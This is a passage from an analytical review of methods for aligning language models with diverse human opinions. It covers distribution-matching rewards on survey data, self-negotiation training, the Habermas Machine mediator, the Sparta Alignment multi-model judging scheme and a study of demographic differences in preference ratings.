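Two other results matter more for opinions. First, in some runs, a category with a positive target fell below 2% of responses despite the supervised warm-up, and the reward did nothing to restore it once it was missing from the groups. Second, the general-knowledge prompts had listed the five valid answers, but people's views on a contested question rarely come as such a list. When the prompts no longer included the list, the average divergence more than doubled, and between 10% and 24% of answers were not among the five.

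### Training on survey answers

Arabi and colleagues tested their version on opinions, but they wrote the shares in the prompt, so the test measures whether a model can act on a distribution it has been told. Even this is hard. When asked to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave heads a probability of 68%, and training lowered this only to 4%. On prompts from GlobalOpinionQA and a task about drawing coloured balls, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond unavoidable sampling noise. When the prompts left out the shares and the model had to infer opinions from the respondent's country, training still removed 56% to 69% of this error across the two tasks.

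Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, apply the idea to real survey data without revealing the shares. Their method, DVR, trains Qwen3-4B on 174 questions from OpinionQA:

1. The prompt describes one American respondent by up to 12 attributes, such as age, party and religion, and asks a survey question. The model writes eight answers.
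2. For each question and each group the respondent belongs to, the algorithm keeps a running average of the model's answers, made up of 80% of the old value and 20% of the new one.
3. The algorithm picks one of the respondent's groups at random. Each answer earns the group's human share minus the running average, with a cumulative version for answers on a scale.
4. An answer earns another point if it matches what that respondent said, and 0.1 for correct formatting.

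The running average is necessary because two respondents from the same group rarely face the same question in one batch.

Adding the gap to a reward for matching individuals is a compromise. If the respondents' descriptions carried no useful information about the car ban, the two rewards, weighted equally, would balance at a 67/27/7 split, again ignoring GRPO's division and KL penalty. The smallest group would then keep only a third of its proper share.

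Ma and colleagues compared DVR with the same training without the gap, and with supervised training on the groups' distributions. The "group pattern" column gives the correlation between the model and the survey in how groups differ from the overall population. Each cell gives the result on training questions for new respondents, then the result on 65 new questions.

| Method | Divergence | Group pattern | Matches individual |
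|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shares for everyone | 0.007 / 0.006 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 46% / 51% |
| Untrained model | 0.169 / 0.120 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 40% / 51% |
| Supervised on distributions | 0.008 / 0.031 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 47% / 46% |
| RL, individual match only | 0.104 / 0.103 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 52% / 54% |
| DVR | 0.068 / 0.088 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 52% / 53% |

DVR reduces the divergence by 34.5% on the training questions and by 14.6% on new ones, compared with rewarding individual matches alone. But a low divergence does not show that a model captures differences between groups. The method in the first row ignores these differences and predicts the population's overall answer shares for every respondent, yet no trained model has a lower divergence. For the new questions, it takes those shares from the same answers it is predicting. Supervised training also produces predictions close to the overall shares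 for every respondent.

On new questions, however, DVR matches the distribution of human answers less closely than supervised training does, with almost three times the divergence. Its higher rate of individual matches is partly due to concentrating its answers, which raises the match rate as in the car-ban example. A model that reproduces the spread of opinion must often disagree with any one person. The group-pattern score measures the direction of group differences but not their size, so a model that exaggerated every difference between Democrats and Republicans threefold could still score perfectly. The two models also differ in more than their training objective, because DVR's model reasoned before answering while the supervised model answered directly.

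*ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also favours rewards based on gaps, with similar reservations. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. PPO with a reward for popular answers lowered the match with people's answer distributions from 81.3 to 80.4 out of 100, while GRPO with a reward based on the logarithmic gap between human and model shares raised it to 83.9. Because the algorithm also changed, the difference can't be attributed to the reward alone, and a supervised baseline scored higher than both, at 84.5.

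### What supervised training carries over

Jo's October 2026 study looks at how far distribution matching extends beyond its training data. It uses no reinforcement learning. Jo fine-tunes the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the shares themselves, by minimising the cross-entropy

−sum over answers of (human share × log of the model's probability)

which is lowest when the two distributions are equal. One dataset is OpinionQA, with 1,506 multiple-choice questions. The other has 8,714 questions from *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, and needs short written answers.

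On OpinionQA, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.12 on training questions and 0.13 on new ones, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. The strongest baseline used the correct distribution to choose a separate temperature for each question, and reached 0.11. Despite this unfair advantage, changing the temperature can't change how the model ranks the answers. If the model prefers the public's least popular option, flattening its probabilities can at most make the options equally likely.

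Training on one topic also helped with others. Jo trained on each of eight topics separately, and results improved for all but one pairing of training and test topics. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on Covid and politics, and on the culture around technology after training on technology.

The gains on written answers generalized less well to new questions. On *Family Feud*, the total variation distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from about 0.74 to 0.60 on training questions and 0.67 on new ones. The model gave none of the public's answers on about 30% of questions before training, and on 20% of new questions afterwards.

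Training had inconsistent effects on other abilities. Training on OpinionQA made the model worse at most of the general-knowledge topics shown, perhaps because it learned to hedge between the letters A to D. Training on *Family Feud* made it better at them, but the model then cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines.

Neither Jo nor Ma and colleagues test on a new population. Their survey answers all come from Pew's panel of Americans, and Jo's training pools the respondents, so the gains on new questions don't show whether the model would match the answers of Nigerians, or even of a subgroup of Americans such as Republicans.

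### How a small distance hides a missing view

In the earlier example, people split 70/20/10 over three answers and the model splits 70/30/0. The table compares this model with a second one, using each model's total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) and Jensen-Shannon divergence from the people's split.

| Prediction | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | People whose answer never appears |
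|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.10 | 0.007 | None |
| 70/30/0 | 0.10 | 0.040 | One in ten |

Total variation treats the two as equally good. Jensen-Shannon divergence separates them, but 0.040 is still low by the standards of this research. DVR averages 0.068 on its training questions, so a model could omit the answers of a tenth of the public on every question and still score better. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting missing answers separately from the overall distance, along with the uncertainty in the human shares.

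The signed gap also gives no reward to unsampled answers during training. If ten responses split 7/3/0 across three answers, the first answer gets a reward of 0 and the second −0.1. After GRPO subtracts the mean of −0.03, the first has an advantage of +0.03 and the second −0.07. The update therefore makes the majority answer more likely, even though its share was already correct, and does not directly raise the probability of the missing answer.

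Cross-entropy does not have this problem, because it covers every answer on the list whether or not the model has produced it, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of a view that people hold approaches zero. When a survey supplies both the list and the shares, supervised training is the more natural choice. The main argument for reinforcement learning is that it may do less damage elsewhere. In the tests by Arabi and colleagues on artificial distributions such as biased coins, cross-entropy fitted the training targets better but cost 10 points on a general-knowledge test and 23 on one of following instructions, while their reward changed these scores by less than 2 points. (On the opinion and ball-drawing tasks, it did cost 2.1 points of general knowledge.)

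Reinforcement learning also suits free text, where a classifier can sort finished responses into views but nobody can list every wording in advance. Rare views are most at risk, because the reward can't reinforce a view that the policy never expresses. A developer would have to add the missing views to the policy first, as Kulkarni and colleagues did with their five languages, and keep checking during training that the policy still expresses them.

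## Models trained by negotiating with or judging one another

A model that reproduces the public's 50/30/20 split on the car ban can inform a city council, but the council still has to decide. When people must act together, one answer that most of them can accept may be more useful than a faithful sample of their opinions. Two recent methods train language models by having them negotiate with or judge one another, with almost no human feedback. Both improve the models on some tests, but it is much less clear whether either represents people who disagree.

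### Two copies of one model negotiate

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained Qwen3-14B to settle disputes by having it talk to a copy of itself. Gemini-3-Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas for the project. About 40% concern friends and family, 30% high-stakes professional decisions and 30% everyday etiquette. It also wrote 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that wants the cheapest option and one that wants to invest in premium resources. Each negotiation works as follows:

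1. The algorithm draws a dilemma and a pair of personas. One persona goes to the model in training and the other to a frozen copy of it.
2. The two exchange messages for up to seven turns. Their instructions are to stay true to their personas, take the other side's aims into account and advance "Collective Agency", a value that the company Integral AI developed.
3. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the two have agreed on a single concrete plan. If they have, the negotiation ends.
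4. The model in training writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores the result from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. A negotiation that ends without agreement scores 0.

The algorithm runs eight negotiations for each dilemma and compares their scores using GRPO. It then adjusts the probability of the dialogue messages, leaving out the final write-up, because the researchers wanted to improve the model's negotiating and regarded the write-up as simple summarising.

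### What the training achieved

Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared the trained model with the original Qwen3-14B and with a "single-agent" version, which had learned Collective Agency without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which its verdict changed. The table shows how often the first model won when the models sampled their answers at random.

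| Comparison | Resolving conflicts | Collective Agency, conflict questions | Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained v original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Single-agent v original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |
| Negotiation-trained v single-agent | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |

The model trained on Collective Agency alone (second row) became worse at resolving conflicts, apparently because it learned to propose plans that fit the value but weren't practical. Negotiation training avoided this problem but made the model somewhat worse on open-ended questions.

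The gains over the original model are modest. When the models always chose the most probable next word, the win rate fell to 57.1% for resolving conflicts and to 51.8% for Collective Agency on open-ended questions. Each test had only 100 questions, so the standard error of each win rate is at least 5 points, and both results could be due to chance.

General ability stayed about the same. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 85.9% on a test of following instructions and fell from 28.6% to 26.6% on a set of hard science questions. Scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems rose by about 2 points each, but each set has only 30 problems.

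It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from negotiating. The single-agent model trained on different questions and scored its own answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored the negotiations. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the components separately. A useful baseline would be a single model trained to write resolutions for the same dilemmas and personas, with the same judge but no dialogue.

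The judge is a weak point. To check it, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rescore 100 successful negotiations with the same rubric. The two judges gave the same score in 28% of cases, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.24. GPT-5.2 was consistent with itself (0.93), so the rubric is clear enough for one model to apply consistently, but the two models evidently apply it differently.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that GRPO only needs scores that rank negotiations correctly, and that GPT-5.2's average score rises with GPT-4o-mini's, from 2.00 to 3.22, 3.42 and 3.58. But GRPO ranks individual negotiations, and averages can rise steadily even when the judges often disagree about which of two negotiations is better. The lowest average is also based on only two cases. The check covered a mixture of dilemmas, while GRPO compares negotiations about the same dilemma, where the differences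 are probably smaller and harder to judge.

### Why any agreement beats an impasse

Suppose seven of the eight negotiations end in agreements that score 4, and the eighth ends in an impasse that scores 0. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32, so each agreement gets an advantage of +0.38 and the impasse gets −2.65. If all eight had ended in agreements scoring 4, every advantage would be zero. The impasse therefore makes the model more likely to repeat seven agreements that are no better than usual.

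The penalty is the same no matter why the two sides failed to agree. The rubric gives 1 point to a plan that reduces people's agency through coercion or dependency, so such a plan would earn more than an honest impasse if the other judge accepted it as an agreement.

That judge offers some protection because it is instructed to reject vague principles without specific actions, and cases where one side gives in unwillingly. But it is also instructed to reject cases where the two sides "agreed to disagree" or postponed the decision, which can be the most accurate descriptions of where two people stand on a contested moral question.

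During training, the share of test negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues note that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. A penalty for failing to agree is reasonable when the parties must act and delay does harm, as in a hospital, but it makes less sense as a general lesson about how to handle disagreement over values.

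### Whose values are in the negotiation?

Most of the opposing personas differ in working style. One wants a rigid plan and the other a flexible one, or one prefers formal business memos and the other casual conversation. None represents a religion, culture or political group, and no one consulted people who hold the positions. The algorithm draws personas separately from dilemmas, so the question of which of two patients should get the last ventilator can be assigned to a persona that prefers formal memos and one that prefers casual conversation.

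Disagreements like these are also easy to settle. Even the hardest pair of personas, one favoring a perfectly orderly plan and the other an element of chaos, reached agreement 82.5% of the time. The test questions were better in this respect because each had a pair of personas written for it.

The two sides also share a higher goal, Collective Agency, which Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025) define in *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* as the "infinite expansion" of agency across spacetime. Its four aspects are knowledge, benevolence, power (the capacity to carry out one's intentions) and vitality (the ability to renew, grow and endure). Part of their argument for this goal is that compressing many human values into one objective lets a single outlook dominate, and that an open-ended goal leaves room for different value systems to coexist.

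The training still reduces each outcome to one score, and that score reflects an outlook that values growth and power, which many people rank below duty, restraint or obedience to God. The rubric lists rigidity alongside domination as grounds for a score of 0, although some communities would call their own rigidity faithfulness. It also instructs the judge to reward solutions in which everyone gains and not to reward compromise. But when several patients need the last ventilator, only one can have it, so an answer that admits the loss to the others may score lower than one that avoids mentioning it.

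The evidence for Collective Agency is about whether models can learn it. In the 2025 experiment, gpt-oss-20b scored its own answers during training, and GPT-4.1 preferred the trained version to the original in 87.2% of the comparisons it judged consistently. The published prompts are for tasks such as writing a family holiday itinerary or a plan for a tidier home office, which don't divide people by their values.

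One printed negotiation shows how the shared goal affects the dialogue. A client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona stands for confidentiality and the other for justice. The confidentiality persona accepts in its first message that Collective Agency also requires helping the prisoner, and neither persona seriously objects after that. The final answer is that the therapist should guide the client towards a voluntary confession, which supposedly "ensures the innocent person is exonerated".

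The answer doesn't say what the therapist should do if the client refuses, which is what makes the case difficult. GPT-5.2 still preferred it to the original model's answer, partly because the original overpromised that the prisoner would go free, even though the preferred answer makes the same promise.

### The Habermas Machine: mediating between real people

A Google DeepMind system also looks for common ground, but among positions that come from people who hold them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

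In the experiments, groups of about five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. A fine-tuned language model drafted many candidate group statements, and a personalised reward model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the statements shown to the group. The participants then ranked these statements and wrote critiques of the winner. The system drafted revised statements in response, and the participants ranked those too.

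The study had 5,734 participants. In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator, and was trained and offered a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the critique stage. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time, which suggests that the critiques helped.

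Opinions also converged after mediation. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a group, so an 80/20 split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average in mediated groups, but did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

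Much of this success depends on data from real people. The reward model, built on an old and relatively small language model, learned from rankings by earlier participants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that it worked better than a much larger general-purpose model given only instructions. *Learning to Negotiate* has no comparable data, because no human judges whether a resolution is acceptable.

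Common ground in the 2026 paper is also broader than agreement in *Learning to Negotiate*. A group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. The agreement judge in *Learning to Negotiate* would probably count such a statement as a failure.

### What happens to the minority

An earlier version of the Habermas Machine combined predicted scores, using rules that ranged from taking the average to taking the least satisfied person's score. The 2024 version combines rankings, so, unlike MaxMin-RLHF, it doesn't need different people's scores to share a scale.

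Ranking alone doesn't protect minorities, though. Suppose three of five residents rank a full car ban first, a ban with exemptions second and no ban third, and the other two rank them in the opposite order. The full ban beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, the voting rule that the 2026 paper gives as an example. The two opponents gain something only if the candidates include a statement that the majority prefers to a blunt call for a ban, perhaps one that also acknowledges the needs of disabled residents.

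The statements moved towards the minority. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the weight given to their opinions rose from 0.29 in the initial statements to 0.36 after the critiques.

This is good evidence that the system doesn't simply side with the majority, but it is hard to infer much about a statement's content from its position on a line. A statement could lie 29% of the way towards the minority because it explains both sides, or because it gives a mild version of the majority's view and leaves out the minority's reasons. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view or summarised the opinions fairly.

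Participants also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no link between how often the statements leaned towards the majority and how far participants moved that way. People may have moved because they heard good arguments, but this null result cannot rule out subtler pressure.

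All of this concerns groups of five. For larger numbers, the 2026 paper suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. If a fifth of the residents oppose the ban and two of them sit at each table, every table might produce a statement in favour, leaving the next stage with no opposing statement to combine. The paper warns that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements.

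### Consensus or representation

More fundamentally, consensus may be the wrong thing to optimise. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that consensus can conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus as its goal. The 2024 paper anticipates part of this objection by stressing that a range of views may persist after deliberation.

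Other systems include disagreement in their output. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, a platform that groups participants by their votes to map where they disagree, and with work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a slate of statements that represents opinions proportionally. In a town that splits 60/40 on the car ban, a slate of five could contain three statements in favour and two against. The slate represents the minority more fairly, but it doesn't give the council a decision. It is more useful for showing the council which opinions it would be overriding, while a single statement is more useful for drafting a policy people can accept.

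Language models without special training tend to under-represent minority views when they summarise opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that 18 models did this systematically when summarising 3,000 opinions it had collected from Americans on ten questions.

The same study tested language models as judges. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it, among other qualities. When language models rated the same summaries for the same people, the correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4. Only one person rated each item, so some of the mismatch is noise in the human ratings. Even so, a small model trained on such ratings reached an average of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in that comparison. A negotiation reward could likewise be trained on people's ratings,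 by asking those who hold each position whether the outcome respects it.

### Sparta Alignment: ten models as rivals and judges

Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, use a group of models to produce preference data without human raters. They started with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and fine-tuned each on a different kind of data, such as code, scientific literature or conversations with chatbots. The models then went through eight rounds of training, each with 1,000 prompts:

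1. Two models answer the same prompt. The second is a random opponent 60% of the time, and otherwise one of the five closest to the first in reputation.
2. The other eight models score both answers out of ten. The algorithm averages their scores, giving more weight to judges with higher reputations.
3. The answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one in a training pair. Its author gains reputation and the loser's author loses some.
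4. At the end of the round, all ten models learn from all the pairs through DPO.

The researchers argue that a model judging its own answers tends to favour them, and that its answers are too alike to provide useful comparisons. Using several models should reduce both problems. In their tests, ten different models did 18.5% better on average than ten copies of the best one.

### One weighted vote

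Suppose the prompt asks whether a guest should open a present in front of the host. Answer A says yes and answer B says no, and the eight judges have these invented scores and reputations:

| Judges | Reputation of each | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Five | 1 | 5 | 7 |

With equal votes, B would win narrowly, by 6.25 to 6.13. With reputation weights, the averages are

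A: (3 × 2 × 8 + 5 × 1 × 5) / 11 = 6.64

B: (3 × 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 × 7) / 11 = 5.91

A wins, although five of the eight judges preferred B. All ten models, including those five, then learn to prefer A.

The algorithm also widens the gap between judges by reducing the vote of one more low-ranked model each round, starting with the second. The first model's vote is multiplied by 0, the next by 0.1, the next by 0.2 and so on, and each multiplier stays fixed even if the model's reputation recovers. One model therefore loses its vote after a single round of duels, and by the eighth round seven of the ten have reduced votes. If the five judges who preferred B had the first five multipliers, their combined weight would be 1, half that of a single judge from the other side.

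The formula for updating reputations also favours those already ahead. Jiang and colleagues multiply the gap between the two answers' scores by a measure of how much the model's reputation has recently fluctuated, and then by

the larger of |Φ(z) − Φ(−z)| and a small minimum

Here z is the difference between the two models' reputations, adjusted for their fluctuations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts z into an estimated chance of winning. The factor has the same value whoever wins (0.68 at z = 1), although the paper describes it as rewarding unexpected victories over stronger opponents. A favourite that wins therefore gains as much as an underdog that wins by the same margin, if their reputations have fluctuated equally. In chess ratings, which inspired the method, the favourite would gain much less.

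### Strong results, but hardly any on culture

The researchers count Sparta Alignment as the leader on 10 of 12 datasets. Accuracy rose from 77.8% for the best initial model to 81.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 59.9% to 66.2% on medical exam questions. Scores for following instructions, judged by Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 5.36 to 7.12 out of ten.

Only three of the datasets measure how well a model adapts to different cultures. They are versions of NormAd, and they give the model a country, a country's values or a rule of thumb to work from.

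| NormAd version | Best initial model | Best rival method | Sparta Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.8% |
| Country's values | 68.1% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Rule of thumb | 70.0% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

The method made no difference on the first version and tied with a rival on the third. The count of ten includes that tie as a win. Each test set has 132 questions, so the 1.9-point lead on the second version amounts to two or three questions, and the paper does not mark it as statistically significant. NormAd has one correct answer per question, so it doesn't test whether a model represents dissenters.

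### Could winners' standards crowd out the rest?

Giving winners more influence makes sense when winning is evidence of good judgement. If a model solves more equations, its opinion of other solutions probably deserves more weight. The experiments support this for tasks with a shared standard. Accuracy on the grade-school maths problems fell from 81.3% to 76.5% without reputation updates, and to 78.1% without the permanent reductions.

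But the evidence that reputation tracks ability is weaker than these results suggest. The average correlation between a model's reputation and its performance across all the datasets was only 0.21. On questions of value, it isn't clear what ability would mean, since a model wins a duel by giving the answer the current judges prefer.

If one of the ten models had learned from the texts of a small religious community, its answers on family life might lose most of their duels because the other models apply different standards. Its reputation would fall, and its vote would shrink, perhaps permanently. DPO would also train it to prefer the answers that beat its own, so after eight rounds its answers might no longer reflect the community's standards. Equal votes would slow this process but not stop it, because the model would still be one judge among many. Modular Pluralism would leave the community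 model unchanged even if its answers matched no other model's.

No experiment has tested this scenario, because the ten models differ in skills rather than values, but some results are consistent with it. The models' reputations separated into lasting tiers. The average difference in meaning between the ten models' answers fell by about a fifth during training, from 0.178 to 0.142, though it was still slightly higher than for answers sampled from a single model trained on its own judgements. Jiang and colleagues warn that a biased model with a high reputation could spread its bias to the others.

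Some evidence also points against complete lock-in. On two of the three NormAd tests, the model that was best at the start was not the best at the end, so models can overtake one another in performance even though a model's vote never recovers once reduced.

A developer could limit the damage by keeping a separate reputation for each kind of task and weighting votes equally on questions without a correct answer. It would be safer still not to train every model on preference pairs made from such questions. A direct test would be to include a model trained on one community's texts in the duels and have members of that community compare its answers from before and after.

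## Training on ratings from 1,095 people in two countries

The methods in the previous section train models with almost no human feedback. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead collected 27,375 ratings from people in the United States and Germany. They then trained models on different groups' ratings and on the same ratings processed in different ways. The choice of group made a small difference and the processing made a larger one, but a single automated judge measured both.

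### The people and what they rated

The researchers recruited 1,095 participants online. Of these, 563 lived in the United States, 525 lived in Germany, and seven didn't say. The sample was young and fairly liberal. About 44% were 30 or younger, and 587 people placed themselves on the liberal side, compared with 208 on the conservative side. 748 participants were White and 138 were Black.

Each person read five answers from a chatbot and used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate each one for toxicity, stereotypical gender bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, and helpfulness. All the prompts concerned gender, and some were openly insulting to women. The answers came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, an open model without safety filtering. To vary the answers, the researchers gave the model either no instruction or one of four instructions: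 to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality.

About three people rated each of 1,761 answers. Raters of the same answer gave different ratings in 85% of cases, although this counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different.

### How the groups' judgements differed

Ali and colleagues estimated the effects of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country together. The table lists every statistically significant difference, along with the result for country.

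| Comparison | Quality rated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men v women | Toxic | 0.82 |
| | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 |
| Conservatives v liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 |
| | Emotionally aware | 1.27 |
| Black v White | Sensitive and open | 1.58 |
| | Emotionally aware | 1.44 |
| Aged 51–60 v 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 |
| Germany v United States | All five | 0.86 to 1.08, none significant |

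The abstract reports the first row as men rating answers "18% less toxic", but an odds ratio of 0.82 means that the odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. If 30% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 26% of otherwise similar men would. Likewise, if 40% of White participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 49% of Black participants would. (The abstract also gives 27.9% as the conservatives' difference on emotional awareness. That figure belongs to sensitivity.)

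These differences are probably real. The analysis tested 70 effects, and all seven significant ones had p-values of about 0.01 or lower. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. The lack of a country effect is harder to interpret, because the study covers one topic in two wealthy Western countries.

### From ratings to trained models

For DPO, the researchers paired answers and treated the higher-rated one as preferred, or the less toxic one when training against toxicity. Each participant saw only five randomly drawn answers, so few people can have rated two answers to the same prompt. Most pairs must therefore compare ratings from two different people, and if one rates more strictly than the other, the pair can record a preference that neither person holds.

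The researchers trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions with safety behaviour removed or weakened. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time.

### One group's ratings against another's

In the first experiment, each model was trained on one group's ratings, and the groups being compared supplied equal numbers of ratings. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity scores by 0.035 compared with training on men's. Liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservatives', and White participants' ratings raised it by 0.046 compared with Black participants'. Each of these two differences amounts to about five more "aware" answers in every hundred. All three differences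 were statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

Ali and colleagues attribute these gaps to fundamental differences in how groups evaluate harm and emotional quality. The ratings alone don't establish this. DPO uses only the order of two answers, so if men had rated every answer a little less toxic than women did, the order would be the same and the two models should be similar. The groups must have ordered some answers differently, or one group's ratings must have given a weaker signal. Women and men agreed among themselves equally about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 for both, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which is some evidence against the second explanation. An alpha that low also means that neither group has a single view for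 a model to learn.

### Keeping disagreement

The next comparison kept the raters and changed how their disagreements entered the training data.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer, rounded | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

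Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

The second row is a problem for this conclusion, because averaging removes all disagreement about an answer yet achieved 95% of the effect. The researchers describe the two strategies as comparable. Majority voting probably did badly because, with about three raters and a five-point scale, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. If three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, majority voting picks one of these ratings at random, while averaging uses all three. This would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one rater. The last row mostly reflects a lack of data, since raters agreed fully on only about 250 answers.

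Keeping every rating in the data also doesn't keep the disagreement in the model, because DPO still pools everyone's preferences into one policy.

### Five points or two

Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198, so the finest scale did 22% better than the coarsest. (The reported p-values for the five-point scale's lead are 0.0141 over two points and 0.0140 over three, although the text calls only the second one marginal, so one of them may be a misprint.)

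The researchers made the shorter scales by merging categories after participants had given their ratings. For the two-point version, they also dropped every neutral rating. The result is good evidence against discarding detail that raters have already given, but weaker evidence about how people would have answered if offered only "agree" and "disagree". The researchers recommend collecting such ratings directly.

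### Does DPO beat GRPO?

The last experiment trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. The corresponding changes with GRPO were 0.020 and 0.029, about an eighth and a third as large.

The GRPO training seems to have barely changed the models. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions reported in the appendix, all seven GRPO models scored within 0.2 points of their starting versions, while the matching DPO models moved by up to 2.2 points in either direction. A different learning rate or a longer run might have given another result.

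The reward is another possible cause. It converts a human rating into a number. For example, if a participant is asked whether an answer is toxic, "strongly disagree" becomes 1 and "disagree" becomes 0.8. But during GRPO training the model writes new answers that no participant has rated, and the published formulas don't show how these were scored. DPO avoids this problem because it learns from the answers people rated. The experiment therefore supports DPO for a small, fixed set of ratings like this one, but it can't show that DPO is better in general. The successful uses of GRPO in earlier sections all had a reward that could score new answers.

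### Safety and inclusion

Ali and colleagues ask how developers should balance expert and user judgement. They conclude that inclusive approaches make models safer, although their title refers to trade-offs. They argue that people from different groups notice different harms, so treating minority ratings as noise may discard warnings. They want developers to audit regularly which groups dominate their data, and to use technical expertise to support broad participation rather than replace it.

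The results on disagreement are their main evidence, and averaging did almost as well there. The group comparisons, by contrast, suggest that including more groups can worsen the judge's scores. Going by those scores, a developer who wanted the least toxic model would train only on women's ratings, and one who wanted the most emotionally aware model would leave out Black and conservative raters.

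Whether this is a real loss depends on whose judgment is used. GPT-4o-mini judged all the models, regardless of whose ratings they were trained on. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so they may apply a different standard. They might well prefer the model trained on their own ratings, but the study didn't ask them.

Lower toxicity is also a poor sign of representation, because nearly everyone is better off without threats and insults. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on awareness ratings (0.083). Training on awareness ratings alone also cut toxicity, by about 0.146. Training on either set of ratings seems to have produced much the same general improvement. These results don't show whether a conservative German's view of family life appears in the answers. The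 researchers set out to study how standard training flattens differences and don't claim to have built a pluralistic model.

### Preferences for answers that nobody offered

Human raters, like the reward functions of Halpern and colleagues, can only rank the answers they are given. A conservative participant in Ali and colleagues' study could reward a conservative answer only if an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model had written one, perhaps while role-playing a Republican voter.

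Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this limit is in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by surveying 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions from research on world values, either traditional versus secular-rational values or survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. Preferences in every country varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

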